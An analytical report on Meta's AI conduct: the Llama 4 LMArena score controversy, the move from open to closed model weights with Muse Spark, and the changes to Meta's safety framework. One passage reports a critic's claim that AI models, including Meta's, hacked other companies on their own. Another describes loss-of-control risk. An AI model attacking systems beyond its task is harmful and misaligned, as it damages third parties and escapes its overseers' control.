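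- chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Suppose A scores 1417 and B scores 1317. B's score minus A's is −100, and dividing by 400 gives −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is 0.562, so the chance that a visitor prefers A is 1 / 1.562, or about 64%, leaving ties aside. A 10-point lead gives a chance of only 51.4%, so models that are nearly equal can be several places apart.

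These probabilities reflect which answer people prefer, which is not always the correct one. Surge AI reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though it sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in criticising free votes. A developer can therefore score higher by training a model to write what voters enjoy, such as long, friendly answers with headings and bullet points. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper published the month before Llama 4 came out, warned that some models might have adapted too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

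In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer could gain this way. They trained three copies of one small model, varying only the share of training data that came from LMArena conversations, and compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult LMArena prompts. The copy trained on no LMArena data won 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained on 70% won 49.9%. On a general knowledge exam, the two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9% respectively. Training on LMArena data clearly made the model better at LMArena's kind of question without raising its score on the knowledge exam. An AI judge picked the winners, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human voters.

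### April 2025

Before the launch, the press reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 because of weak benchmark results. Other companies were meanwhile citing LMArena rankings when they announced new models. On 27 March, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI's latest update to GPT-4o had just reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5.

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April and credited its LMArena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version, listed on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had taken second place, again behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging by its name, the version probably dated from 26 March, ten days before the launch.

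Developers who tried the released model soon noticed the difference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Maverick did noticeably worse on other platforms than on LMArena, even when testers gave it the instructions Meta recommended. Researchers then found an explanation in the small print of Meta's materials. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, the version Meta sent to LMArena was "optimized for conversationality".

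LMArena can also adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, an option it calls style control. With this adjustment, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explained part of its high rank. Voters may also have liked its tone, which style control doesn't adjust for.

Two days after the launch, LMArena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised to please human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 comparisons, with the questions, answers and votes. According to The Decoder, the experimental Maverick's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In Surge AI's example, a user asked for the time and the model answered with bold text, emojis and several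 bulleted options.

LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 11 April. TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

The new ranking probably made Maverick look worse than it was. On Epoch AI's index, Maverick scores 133, while the original versions of those three models score between 128 and 130. The Decoder also pointed out that many models on LMArena were only slightly apart, and a model can lose votes there for a plain style. Maverick was well behind the best models of April 2025, but its general ability was at least as good as that of most of the best models from 2024.

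Some other early criticism of Llama 4 was mistaken. Artificial Analysis had marked down answers that said "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. When it accepted them, Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

Meta's claims about long documents held up less well. It advertised that Maverick could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once and Scout ten million. In a story comprehension test by the writing site Fiction.live, using texts of 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6%, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's figures were for how much text the models would accept, but a customer could easily have thought the models could use that much.

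### What Meta disclosed

Meta did not hide that the LMArena model was a special version, as its name included the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. Meta told The Verge that it tried many versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model.

Meta did not tell readers that Llama 4's LMArena score didn't apply to the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that many users assumed it did. Meta's label "experimental" was a poor warning, because Google had used the same word in November 2024 for Gemini models that developers could use the same day. One plain sentence beside the score would have prevented the confusion. Meta could also have published the weights of the chat version, or asked LMArena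 to test the release version before the launch.

Meta presented the score misleadingly, but it was a real measure of how much voters liked a model that Meta had built. It was Meta's most prominent evidence that Llama 4 was close to the frontier, which mattered because Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered only models at the frontier. Someone who believed the score would have expected the framework to apply in full, unlike someone who relied on Epoch's index.

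LMArena was partly responsible too. It wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet it had listed the experimental Maverick, which the public could use only on LMArena. Either its staff did not check whether this was the released version, or the policy was loose enough for Meta to think a version of a released model qualified.

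### The test-set allegation and LeCun's account

Some critics made the more serious allegation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions and answers used to score models. A model that has seen the answers can repeat them, so its score no longer shows how it would handle new questions. If true, the allegation would also undermine Meta's scores for the downloadable models. It is much harder to check than the LMArena score because Meta has not published the training data.

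Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said the models' quality was uneven because Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready" and hosting companies were still adjusting their software. Al-Dahle was in a position to know, but he also had a strong interest in denying it. Problems at hosting companies could explain some poor early results, but not the gap on LMArena, where Meta had entered a differently trained model.

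Nobody appears to have published direct evidence for the allegation. LMArena's comparisons could not provide any, because visitors write their own questions and LMArena had no access to Meta's training data.

In January 2026, the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said Llama 4's scores had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests to get higher scores. Slashdot presented this as confirmation that Meta had manipulated its benchmarks.

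LeCun's remarks fit the already public fact that Meta used one version of Maverick for LMArena and released another. They might also mean that Meta switched versions for other benchmarks, which would be new and more serious, but the quoted remarks don't settle this. His complaint was about choosing between models, so it neither supports the test-set allegation nor contradicts Al-Dahle's denial.

LeCun also probably learned about the Llama 4 scores from colleagues. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first LLaMA. He may have been harsher because he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, considers large language models a dead end, and had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership. But he was also criticising a company where he had worked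 for more than a decade.

He was better placed to describe the aftermath. He said Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved, and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If so, Zuckerberg saw the episode as more than ordinary marketing. But he may have been angrier about the weak model and the bad publicity than about how the team had chosen its scores.

### Private testing and picking the best version

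Meta's experimental Maverick came at the end of a much larger series of private tests on LMArena, which lets developers enter unreleased models under made-up names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site, in which they asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43, while OpenAI had 3 across both. They found none from academic laboratories.

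These counts are approximate. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, and the collection period ended just before Llama 4's launch, when Meta was probably testing more than usual. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted models from companies with fewer launches at the time. They also describe the 27 models as coming from a single month, but according to their own records, two were in use in February. Meta was developing Llama 4 models of several sizes, so the 27 were probably not all candidates for the same place on the leaderboard.

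Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to LMArena that its models appeared too rarely. Even so, when LMArena responded, it challenged several of the paper's claims but not the count for Meta.

Private testing can inflate a score because a company that tests many versions and publishes only the highest score will tend to choose one that was lucky. With 3,000 votes, a score is typically about 6 points above or below the model's true strength. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena correctly replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, but a company allowed to choose could still publish the higher one.

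Versions can also differ in actual strength. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The estimates below vary mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much versions differ. The last column converts each gain into the chance of beating an otherwise equal model.

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Chance of winning |
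|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | 11 | 51.6% |
| Singh and colleagues' formula, identical versions, 3,000 votes | 50 | 18 | 52.5% |
| Singh and colleagues' formula, versions that typically differ by 20 points from their average | 50 | 56 | 58.0% |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, main text | 20 | 50 | 57.1% |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, summary of findings | 10 | 100 | 64.0% |

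The last two rows can't both be right, because testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the result. That is a fair criticism of the 100-point estimate. But LMArena's own estimate of 11 points is close to what luck alone would produce if the versions were identical, and companies rarely test 50 identical models.

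LMArena argued that the effect of luck soon disappears as new visitors vote, and that any lasting gain comes from finding a better model, which is what a benchmark should help developers do. This is a good answer when the developer releases the winning version. Meta did not release its winning version, so its score would have misled people even if luck had not raised it.

LMArena also shares conversations from private tests with the developers. Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised the share of the site's prompts a developer received from 5.9% to 19.4%. Meta could have used such conversations to learn what voters liked, though nobody has shown that it trained the experimental Maverick on them.

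The researchers recommended that LMArena publish the scores of all private versions and limit how many a company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. LMArena adopted neither proposal. Under the policy LMArena (2025) described in September, any developer may test several private versions, and LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. The leaderboard lists only models that people can use through published weights, a paid interface or a public service. If LMArena applies that rule to each version separately, the rule would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard.

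### Was this a laggard's conduct or common practice?

Leading companies also tested models privately and competed for leaderboard places, so these practices were not limited to companies that had fallen behind. In April 2024, OpenAI put an unreleased model on the site under the name gpt2-chatbot, and Willison reported that an error message later revealed its maker. Google's experimental Gemini models took first place twice within about a week that November.

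Meta advertised a score from a version that developers could not get. This was less common, and Google's experimental models, for example, were available through its API. But similar behaviour by closed developers would be harder to detect, and Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the version on the leaderboard is the one a developer sells. Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, LMArena could get the release version without Meta's help and show the difference within days. Meta may look exceptional partly because its openness made the discrepancy easier to find.

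Falling behind gave Meta a motive, since second place on LMArena made its gap on Epoch's index look small. But Llama 2 was slightly further behind in July 2023, and Meta published results in which ChatGPT was clearly more truthful than its own model. The comparison is imperfect because Chatbot Arena was only two months old then and offered much less publicity.

Meta's position among open-weight developers also differed between the two launches. Llama 2 was the best model that anyone could download, so Meta could make an impressive claim without stretching the evidence. By April 2025, Chinese developers had taken that lead. Losing it probably did more to make a flattering score valuable to Meta than trailing closed models did, since Meta had trailed those before. Meta's use of the LMArena score is the clearest sign in the Llama 4 release that falling behind loosened its standard for what it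 told people about the model, which is separate from how carefully it tested the model.

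## Keeping weights back, from Behemoth to Muse, and the partial return to open release

After Llama 4, Meta published no weights for a main language model for sixteen months, and held back two flagships, Behemoth and Muse Spark. It released the weights of a small model in August 2026 and of a version of Muse Spark in October, when it was already selling stronger models. Meta gave safety reasons for some of these decisions, but the quality of the models and its plans to sell access explain most of them better.

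### Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for open release

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In his safety argument, he treated accidents and attacks separately. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people can examine them. He thought governments and large companies could hold off an attacker who had the same model but far fewer computers to run it on. He also thought closed development wouldn't keep models from hostile states, because spies could steal the weights. He proposed judging a model by whether it helped people do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find through a search engine.

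The point about computing power is stronger for some attacks than others. A bank that has more computers than a fraudster can check more messages for fraud. Extra computers would do less for a city facing a new disease, because the city would also need vaccines and hospital beds.

Zuckerberg's business argument drew on Meta's experience with Apple, whose rules limit what Meta can build for phones. He did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. If many developers built on Llama, Meta would benefit from their tools and improvements. He also argued that publishing a model would do Meta little harm, because it didn't sell access to its models and competition was so close that no single release gave away much of a lead.

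He was more guarded in interviews. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to publishing everything, and that Meta would withhold a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He also said the economic decision would be harder if the model itself became the product. Meta's later closed models therefore did not break an unconditional promise. Outsiders can easily see when Meta starts selling a model, but they have to rely on Meta's word that a model is too dangerous to publish.

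### Behemoth and the signals of 2025

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, together with the two Llama 4 models it released. Meta was still training Behemoth, which had about two trillion weights, roughly five times as many as Maverick. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* quotes Meta calling it "our most powerful yet" and a teacher for its new models. Developers use a teacher model's answers to train smaller models (distillation), so Meta could get some value from Behemoth without releasing it.

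Accounts of what went wrong with Behemoth come mainly from unnamed sources. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the model to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and some staff doubted that it was good enough to release. In July, The New York Times reported that Alexandr Wang, the new chief AI officer, and a few senior colleagues had discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Its sources called the talks preliminary. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company's position on open source had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models.

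Poor quality is the best explanation for Behemoth's delay. The two reports are consistent with each other and with what happened next, and neither attributes the delay to danger. Meta had also just embarrassed itself with Llama 4's LMArena score, so it had good reason not to release another disappointing model. Safety is a less likely explanation because, by these accounts, Behemoth was not much better than its predecessors and so would have added little risk.

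Meta also had new reasons to protect what it built. When it founded Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, it offered researchers from rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Kahn. It also committed hundreds of billions to computing infrastructure. Competitors could study and reuse whatever Meta published, so publishing a more expensive model meant giving more away.

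On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that is more capable than people and helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025) describes this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

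The letter gave only the safety reason. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg added a commercial one: some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He also repeated the safety concern, but tied it to approaching superintelligence, which nobody had built. He did not describe any ability that made an existing Meta model too dangerous to publish. Only the commercial reason applied to anything Meta was training at the time.

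In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a successor, code-named Avocado, for release in the spring. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Meta might keep the model closed and sell access to it. That description fits Muse Spark, which Meta released as a closed model in April 2026 and was selling through an API by July.

### Muse Spark's closed launch

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its Meta AI app and website, and said it would add the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Meta opened the API only to selected partners, so developers could not simply pay for access. Kahn noted that this made Muse Spark more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

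Meta's public explanation was mostly about engineering. It described Muse Spark as a small first model for checking a new design and training method before building larger ones, which explains the model's size but not why Meta kept the weights private. Meta also said it hoped to open future versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models". Meta thus presented the closure as temporary but gave no end date. An Axios report two days before the launch gave a fuller account of Meta's motives, including both commercial and safety reasons.

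Unlike Behemoth, Muse Spark was strong enough to release. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* placed it in the top five on the Artificial Analysis index.

Meta had a plausible safety reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights. The model would have been the strongest with open weights, so releasing it could have given attackers something new. Meta could also have needed time to prepare it for release outside its own systems. But Meta did not say that a particular ability led to the decision. If one had, Meta could have named it without helping attackers.

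The commercial reasons are easier to document. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Meta is investing in the abilities that matter most for its own products. In Meta's tests, for example, Muse Spark beat every rival on a difficult set of health questions and on a test of searching the web for answers. Closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama. Meta chose it even while trying to win developers back, which suggests that it valued control of the model highly.

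By July, Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 through a paid API. In 2024, one of Zuckerberg's main arguments for publishing weights had been that it would not undercut Meta's revenue, and that no longer held. Meta charged little, though. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Zuckerberg attacked other companies' prices for having "very high margins", and Meta can pay for AI out of its advertising income, unlike companies that depend on selling models. It may therefore have wanted the API to attract customers and put pressure on competitors more than to make an immediate profit. Either aim would be harder if any hosting company could offer the same model.

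The evidence therefore favours business plans as the main reason for the April decision, with safety as a possible second reason. Meta's position relative to the frontier also fits this explanation. It published Llama 2 when it was far behind the best closed models and Llama 4 when it had fallen far behind again, then withheld its flagship's weights once it had a model that people might pay for.

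### The August 2026 essay

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", but Meta was no longer promising to publish its best models.

His safety argument had grown more general since 2024. He now argued that AI is safe when many people have it, because people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He wrote that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly in court, but that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He likewise argued that a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, whereas if everyone had one, defenders could use it to fix their software.

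This argument leaves out the period just after a release. Attackers and defenders can download a model on the same day, but a hospital may take months to update its computers, and an attacker needs only one machine that the hospital has missed. Zuckerberg partly accounted for this problem when he proposed that leading AI companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it could repair critical systems before the public got the finished model. His proposal would help most with systems the government knows about and can reach.

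He was less worried about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered. He favoured tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and said society should adjust if harmful examples began to appear. That would be a reasonable plan for a closed model, which its developer can change after the first warning, but with an open-weight model the adjustment could affect only later releases.

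The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a broader complaint from critics, who thought Zuckerberg was not fully reckoning with the risks of rapid AI development. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to at least three occasions on which AI models had hacked other companies. Meta's models were among those involved. These incidents bear on the claim that competing AI systems will keep one another in check, because the systems themselves did the harm, rather than a person with too much power.

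Zuckerberg's argument for spreading AI widely also doesn't require Meta to publish weights, since free apps and a cheap API would put a model in many people's hands. Publishing weights adds protection against the developer, which could otherwise raise prices, change the model or cut people off. He said the most dangerous scenario would be leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Meta can avoid doing that by selling its best models through an API.

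He also reversed part of his business reasoning in the essay. In 2024 he had argued that open release gave away little advantage because competition was close. In 2026 he wrote that companies copy one another's innovations within months, and concluded that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". If so, a company at the frontier should keep its newest model private for at least that long.

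Competition with China gave him a reason to open older or smaller models. According to Fortune, he argued in the essay that open American models were critical to challenging Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. He asked Washington to loosen restrictions on training data, which he said put American companies at a disadvantage, and defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Llama's licence had forbidden distillation until July 2024, but by 2026 Meta was trying to catch up in open-weight models, so it stood to gain from easier access to data and to other models' answers.

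### Muse Glimmer

Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta then trained the model further on long prompts, reasoning and agentic tasks. People who downloaded Glimmer therefore got some of what Muse Spark had learned, in a much smaller model.

Meta reported that Glimmer beat two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Meta chose the benchmarks, so the comparison may favor Glimmer. Even on Meta's figures, Glimmer was only a modest improvement on models that people could already download, and far weaker than the leading Chinese ones, so it probably added little risk.

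Releasing Glimmer openly also cost Meta few sales, because a customer who needs a model for difficult programming work won't choose it over Muse Spark. Meta gained publicity, developers who might later pay for a larger model, and an American open-weight release to point to on the day it asked Washington for easier rules. Because the safety case and the business case both favoured publishing, the decision is poor evidence of how careful Meta was.

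Glimmer's licence was a bigger change than the model itself. Apache 2.0 lets even Meta's largest competitors use, alter and sell Glimmer, and it has none of the Llama licences' bans on weapons work, fraud and removing a model's refusals. Meta therefore lost its clearest ground for asking hosting sites to remove altered versions. That matters less for a model this small than it would for a more capable one.

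### The pledge to open Muse Spark 1.2

In the video accompanying his essay, Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Mint called Meta's top-of-the-line model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights would follow "in coming weeks". This was a bigger commitment than Glimmer because Meta had started selling version 1.2 only five days earlier.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later, by publishing Muse Spark Open. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, a Reuters report, confirmed the release. By then, Meta had released version 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so version 1.2 was no longer its best model.

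Safety and commercial interest could both explain the delay, though Meta did not explain the date. Meta gave the open model extra safety training, which takes time, because people would run it outside Meta's control, and said the model met the thresholds in its framework. The delay also meant that Meta gave away version 1.2 only when it had something better to sell. The extra training is a sign of caution, but the full evaluation report was not yet out when people began downloading the weights.

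The order of release also fits the marginal-risk argument, because some Chinese open-weight models were stronger by October. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports Meta's own results, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Attackers could therefore already download a model that was better at programming. They may not have been able to download one as good at operating other software, which is also useful for hacking, so the general comparison doesn't settle how much risk the release added.

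Meta's choice of licence is easier to interpret. The table compares the terms it has attached to its open-weight models since 2025.

| Model | Licence | Who needs separate permission from Meta | Training other models on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
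| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Allowed |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue that sell access to the model | Allowed |

The figures for Muse Spark Open come from Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, which reports that revenue is counted across a company and its affiliates over the previous twelve months. By that account, a hosting start-up earning $15 million a year could sell access to the model freely, while one earning $25 million would first have to notify Meta and sign a commercial agreement. A bank of any size that ran the model only for its own staff would apparently need no such agreement.

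The old limit of 700 million users affected only a handful of giant companies, but the new one affects ordinary cloud businesses, which are the most likely to take customers from Meta's own API. Financial Express contrasts the new limit with DeepSeek's permissive licences, which let anyone host a model and charge for it, and describes the limit as a way to protect Meta's investment. The evidence strongly supports that explanation. A safety rule would be unlikely to exempt small hosts, which have the fewest staff to watch for abuse, and the limit doesn't stop a criminal from misusing a private copy.

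Meta probably released the model because of competition with Chinese developers. A company that sells access has little reason to give weights away unless it gains something else, such as developers who would otherwise build on Kimi or DeepSeek. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) described the release as an attempt to strengthen Meta's position against Chinese companies. Meta trailed them in open-weight models, which appears to have pushed it towards publishing. It was much closer to the frontier among closed models, where it had a product to protect.

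Muse Wonder remains closed, and the evidence does not clearly support either reason. Wonder is the most capable series Meta has built, so its weights would be both the riskiest to release and the most commercially valuable to give away. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its API, but the Full version only through its own coding product. This is what one would expect from a company worried about misuse, but also from one that wants people to buy its coding product. If Meta publishes Wonder's weights soon after launching a successor, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

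### Who decides

Meta's internal decision matters especially for open-weight models because the US government may not check them before release. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, cited two unnamed sources as saying that the Trump administration told developers in early August it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. This might make open release more attractive to Meta, since a government test could delay a launch, but nobody has shown that it influenced the release of either model.

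In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was therefore setting up a system in which its independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other AI companies to do something similar. Under the 2025 framework, Meta's senior leaders had approved releases.

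The proposal would show the criteria to directors who do not run the AI business. They could ask why a limit had changed shortly before a launch, and managers would have to answer. But Zuckerberg did not say that the directors could stop a release that failed the criteria, or that they would finish their review beforehand. A review a month later could still lead Meta to withdraw a closed model, but it would be of little use for an open-weight model, because Meta could not withdraw the weights.

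The directors' independence also has limits. Zuckerberg chairs the board and, according to Fortune, holds 61% of Meta's votes while owning 13% of the company, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Reuters described the power as belonging to Meta's independent directors, which would exclude Zuckerberg from the vote, while the essay refers to the whole board. Even if he did not vote, directors would know that he could remove them.

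Meta released the weights, but it does not appear to have announced by November 2026 that the governance change had taken effect. When it published Muse Spark Open, Meta said the model had met its framework's thresholds and did not mention the directors, who may have approved the criteria privately. Without an announcement, outsiders cannot tell whether the new arrangement applied to Meta's largest open-weight release.

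On 15 September, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI*, which carried Bloomberg's report, says he contrasted this with companies that asked others to slow down too. A delay of several months would be good evidence that Meta was willing to accept a setback for safety, because it was trying to catch up and wanted a product on the market.

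However, Zuckerberg did not say which danger Meta had been working on or when the delay took place. It is also unclear what he meant by "Muse", which is Meta's name for both its family of models and a separate personal agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. Bloomberg called the delayed product "the Muse AI tool". If he meant the agent, the delay had nothing to do with whether to publish weights. Meta would also have had a commercial reason to wait, because an agent that handles people's accounts and private messages needs careful security work before launch, and customers would leave quickly if it failed.

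## The 2026 framework and the testing of the Muse models

Meta published a rewritten safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, one day before Muse Spark came out. It covers more of Meta's models than the 2025 framework did and leaves less room to excuse a model by pointing to a rival's, but it drops the instruction "do not release" for high-risk models. Muse Spark was the first model for which Meta published a risk level, which was high before safeguards.

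### The two versions compared

| Clause | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones (in the appendix, only models that exceed them) | Models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones; models at least as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards; any model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
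| Baseline for listing an outcome | Nobody can bring it about with existing tools and resources | Nobody can bring it about with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| High level | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Slightly tighter |
| Response to high | "Do not release", restrict to a core research team, reduce risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Looser |
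| Critical level | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent it | The 2025 test, or further development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter |
| Response to critical | "Stop development", restrict to a few experts | "Develop with mitigations" that bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Looser |
| Subjects | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Those two and loss of control | Tighter |
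| Numerical limits | None | Example limits for several tests | Tighter |
| Reports | Model cards and research papers, with no required contents | A preparedness report for each frontier release, with updates | Tighter |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Tighter |

The change in coverage matters most to a trailing developer. Under the 2025 wording, Meta's models could fall outside its rules if they trailed competitors' models, and Llama 4 Maverick probably did. Meta now has to apply the framework to any model likely to beat its own earlier ones in a dangerous field. Maverick was better at science and coding than Llama 3.1 405B, so it would probably have been covered, and Meta would have had to publish a report on it. Muse Glimmer probably isn't covered, because Meta already had a stronger model when it released Glimmer,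 and a model with 30 billion weights is unlikely to have needed 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.

Meta writes in its change log that "substantially contribute" replaces "uniquely enable" at both upper levels. That overstates the change at the high level, which already depended on significant uplift in 2025. The critical level changed more, because a model can now reach it while still in training. Meta also cut a sentence tying "uniquely enable" to scenarios that "would not occur without this particular model". A model can still be critical if it is "an essential controlling factor", and that is easier to argue when a rival offers something similar. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor" but doesn't specify how large.

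Two of the changes address criticisms of the 2025 version. Zach Stein-Perlman had thought the cybersecurity bar was very high. The old break-in scenario required a model to fully automate an attack on a fully patched network with the best available protection. The new one requires a substantial contribution to breaking into a network with typical protection, although the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The Center for AI Policy had objected that every outcome involved a person misusing a model. Meta has added loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain that ability.

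The looser clauses in the 2026 framework are less loose than their labels suggest. Meta had also told staff in 2025 to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, so such a model could eventually have been released. For a critical model, the old version let development resume once staff had "identified" adequate safeguards, while the new one requires them to have built and validated the safeguards. Meta also dropped the sentence about weighing benefits against risks for every model below the critical level. But it no longer makes stopping the default, and it replaced the rule that only a core team or a few experts could use the model in the meantime with "heightened access controls."

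The timing still looks bad because Meta replaced "do not release" the day before releasing a model it rated high. But the 2025 rules would probably have allowed the same release after the same safeguards. Under the 2025 baseline, Meta might also have rated the model moderate and needed no safeguards.

### The invented example under the new baseline

In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, 30% with a rival's public model and 32% with Meta's. The 2025 rules allowed Meta to compare its model with the rival's and find an uplift of 2 percentage points.

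The rival's model could also have helped Meta earlier, when it was deciding which outcomes to list. A listed outcome had to be "net new", and staff could have argued that an outcome was no longer new if novices could already bring it about with a rival's public model. Version 2 leaves general-purpose AI out of that judgment, so the outcome stays on the list and the starting point is 10%. Meta's model adds 22 points, more than tripling the success rate, so it would be hard to deny that the model is a material factor.

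Meta rewrote its cybersecurity scenarios in the same spirit. The old versions compared the cost of an AI-assisted attack with black-market prices, which rivals' models might already have pushed down. The new versions compare it with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

However, Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, so the control group can still use existing AI models. A study that followed this definition would compare 32% with 30% again. Meta's staff could interpret the threshold strictly but still test models against it with a lenient experiment. The next version could fix this by requiring a control group without AI.

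Meta seems to have used the stricter reading for Muse Spark. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes tests of "bottlenecks", the steps most likely to hold an attacker back, and compares the model with three unnamed open-source models. The best of the three scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7), higher on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0), and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0). Attackers could therefore already download a model about as helpful in two of the three areas. Meta could have called Muse Spark's marginal risk small on this basis, but it rated the risk high.

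Because Muse Spark was a closed model, Meta could add refusals and monitoring and launch on schedule despite the rating. The same rating would be a much bigger obstacle to publishing the weights.

### Muse Spark's biological and chemical tests

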